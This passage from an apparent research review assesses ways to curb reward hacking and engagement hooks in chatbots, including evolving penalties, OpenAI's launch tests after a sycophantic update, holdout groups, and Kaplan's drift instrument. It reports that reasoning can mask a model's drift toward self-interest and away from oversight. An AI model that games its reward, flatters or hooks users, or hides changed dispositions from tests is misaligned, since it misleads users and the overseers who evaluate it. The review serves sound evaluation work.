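Developers can also penalize a habit directly, most simply by correcting for long replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that such a correction did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a more flexible method, Dynalize, which looks for new exploits during training and adds a penalty for each one. In clinical counseling and creative writing, models could train for longer with Dynalize and wrote better, less formulaic replies than models trained on the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits barely changed its accuracy (from 78.5% to 78.6%) and did not prevent reward hacking. Training on whole conversations didn't prevent it either.

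Dynalize could in principle find and penalize teasers, but nobody has tested this. It can act only after a habit has appeared in the model's replies, and only if the program that looks for exploits recognizes the habit as an exploit. The program could miss a teaser that gets a good reward model score and satisfies the user.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping for recommenders. It addresses a different problem, which is that a model can get credit for changing its users. It worked in their small tests but not in their news simulation.

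### Tests that can block a launch

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and might let some users volunteer to try new models early.

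These promised changes address what went wrong in April, but OpenAI's post doesn't report how often the new tests catch a sycophantic model or whether they would have caught the April update.

Ten months later, there was a different kind of public failure when GPT-5.3 Instant reached users with a habit of ending replies with teasers, which OpenAI soon had to reduce. A sycophancy test could easily miss these teasers because they don't flatter anyone. A suitable test may also have existed but run without ChatGPT's system prompt, which may have helped cause the habit. A launch test for hooks should therefore use the product's system prompt and settings and continue past the first reply, since Huang and colleagues found that many hooks appear only later in a conversation.

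### Long-running holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users who keep an old model for months while everyone else moves to newer ones. Comparing the two groups can show whether people tire of a model's habit, come to depend on it, or stop using the product. A one-week A/B test can't measure these outcomes well. No chatbot company seems to have published results from a holdout group.

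The closest evidence comes from Chai's 30-day test, in which the reward model that lengthened conversations most did least to keep users active until day 30. A company that judged only by conversation length would have picked the wrong model for retention. A test lasting several months might change the ranking again.

These groups can be small relative to a popular chatbot's user base. If 30% of users were still active after three months with the old model and 29% with the new one, the company would need about 33,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Interpreting the difference is harder, because the newer model will also differ in speed, knowledge and accuracy, and people may return to a chatbot that does them no good. A more informative holdout group would use an up-to-date model trained without the user signal, and the company would occasionally ask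 both groups whether their conversations had been worth the time.

### Measuring drift between releases

A company can also put the same questions to every release and compare the answers. To do this well, it has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this variation first. The instrument has 30 questions on each of two traits, with six wordings per question. One trait is self-interest, which is tested by whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources or autonomy than its task needs. The other is whether it accepts human oversight. Another 35 questions test whether it refuses harmful requests. Each model answers everything twice, and the difference between the two sets of answers shows how much variation is due to chance.

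Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In the steadiest case, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, the instrument can detect a change of about three percentage points in self-interest. With reasoning off, or with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest detectable change is roughly 6.5 to 11 points. Most of the noise comes from the models' own randomness, so asking more questions helps more than using a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

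The most important finding is that reasoning can hide drift. The table shows how Qwen's answers about self-interest changed as the share of harmful advice in its training grew. Negative numbers mean Qwen gave fewer aligned answers than a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
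| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model would pass a test with reasoning on, even though it had shifted by 30 points without reasoning. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning and 42% without. A few sentences of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift. Readings of the model's internal activity rose steadily with the harmful share, which confirms that training had changed the model even when its answers had not changed. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning on and off.

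Nobody has used the instrument to measure engagement-seeking behavior, and the hiding effect might be weaker for that behavior. One of Kaplan's explanations is that reasoning lets a model's earlier safety training influence its behavior again. Safety training usually doesn't discourage closing offers, so a model that reasons first may still make one.

The method does suit hooks in one respect. Judge models disagree widely about what counts as a hook, but Kaplan points out that a judge's bias cancels out when comparing two versions of a model, as long as the bias is the same for both. A company could therefore learn from changes in a hook score even if it didn't trust the score itself.

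Comparing each retrained release only with its predecessor can miss a gradual rise in hooks. Suppose the share of replies with hooks rises by 2.5 percentage points per release, and the test can't detect changes below three points. Every release would probably pass, but after eight releases the share would have risen by 20 points. A comparison with a fixed older model would detect the rise by the second or third release.

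### The evidence compared

In the table, "hooks" stands for teasers, needless offers and similar ways of prolonging a conversation.

| Mitigation | Where it acts | Kind of evidence | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping independent data in each round | Data | Repeated retraining on text and images (Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Taori and Hashimoto) | Prevents loss of quality; limits weak habits but barely slows strong ones | Hooks in a chatbot whose users' reactions select the data |
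| Limits per conversation or user | Data | Calculation only | Hooks reach 19% instead of 56% in the example | Any effect on a real chatbot's habits |
| Ratings after consequences | User signal | Study with 200 people (Liang and colleagues) | Regret falls from 64% to 23% | Conversation length; flattery that users never detect |
| Charging for the user's time | User signal | Study with 201 people (Wu and colleagues) | 10.4% less time and higher satisfaction, but more needless questions in a separate test | Whether conversations end sooner; the reward without its interactivity score |
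| Penalty for leaving a reference model | Training | Experiments on small models (Ackermann and colleagues) and with a gold reward model | Better finished models, but no gain at equal distance from the reference | Habits that users sincerely prefer |
| Gradient regularization | Training | Experiments on small models (Ackermann and colleagues) | Beats the reference penalty in most tests | Broad preferences, such as a liking for flattery |
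| Penalties updated during training | Training | Experiments in counseling and creative writing | Longer useful training and less formulaic replies | Whether the method recognizes hooks |
| Behavior tests that can block a launch | Release | Company commitment (OpenAI) | No published effect; teasers reached users ten months later | How often the tests catch sycophancy or hooks |
| Long-running holdout groups | Release | Chai's 30-day A/B test, the nearest equivalent | The longest conversations did not bring the best retention | Effects over several months, and benefit to users |
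| Drift measurement | Release | Deliberate fine-tuning of two small models (Kaplan) | Detects self-interest shifts of about 3 points at best; reasoning can hide a 30-point shift | Hooks, sycophancy and large commercial models |
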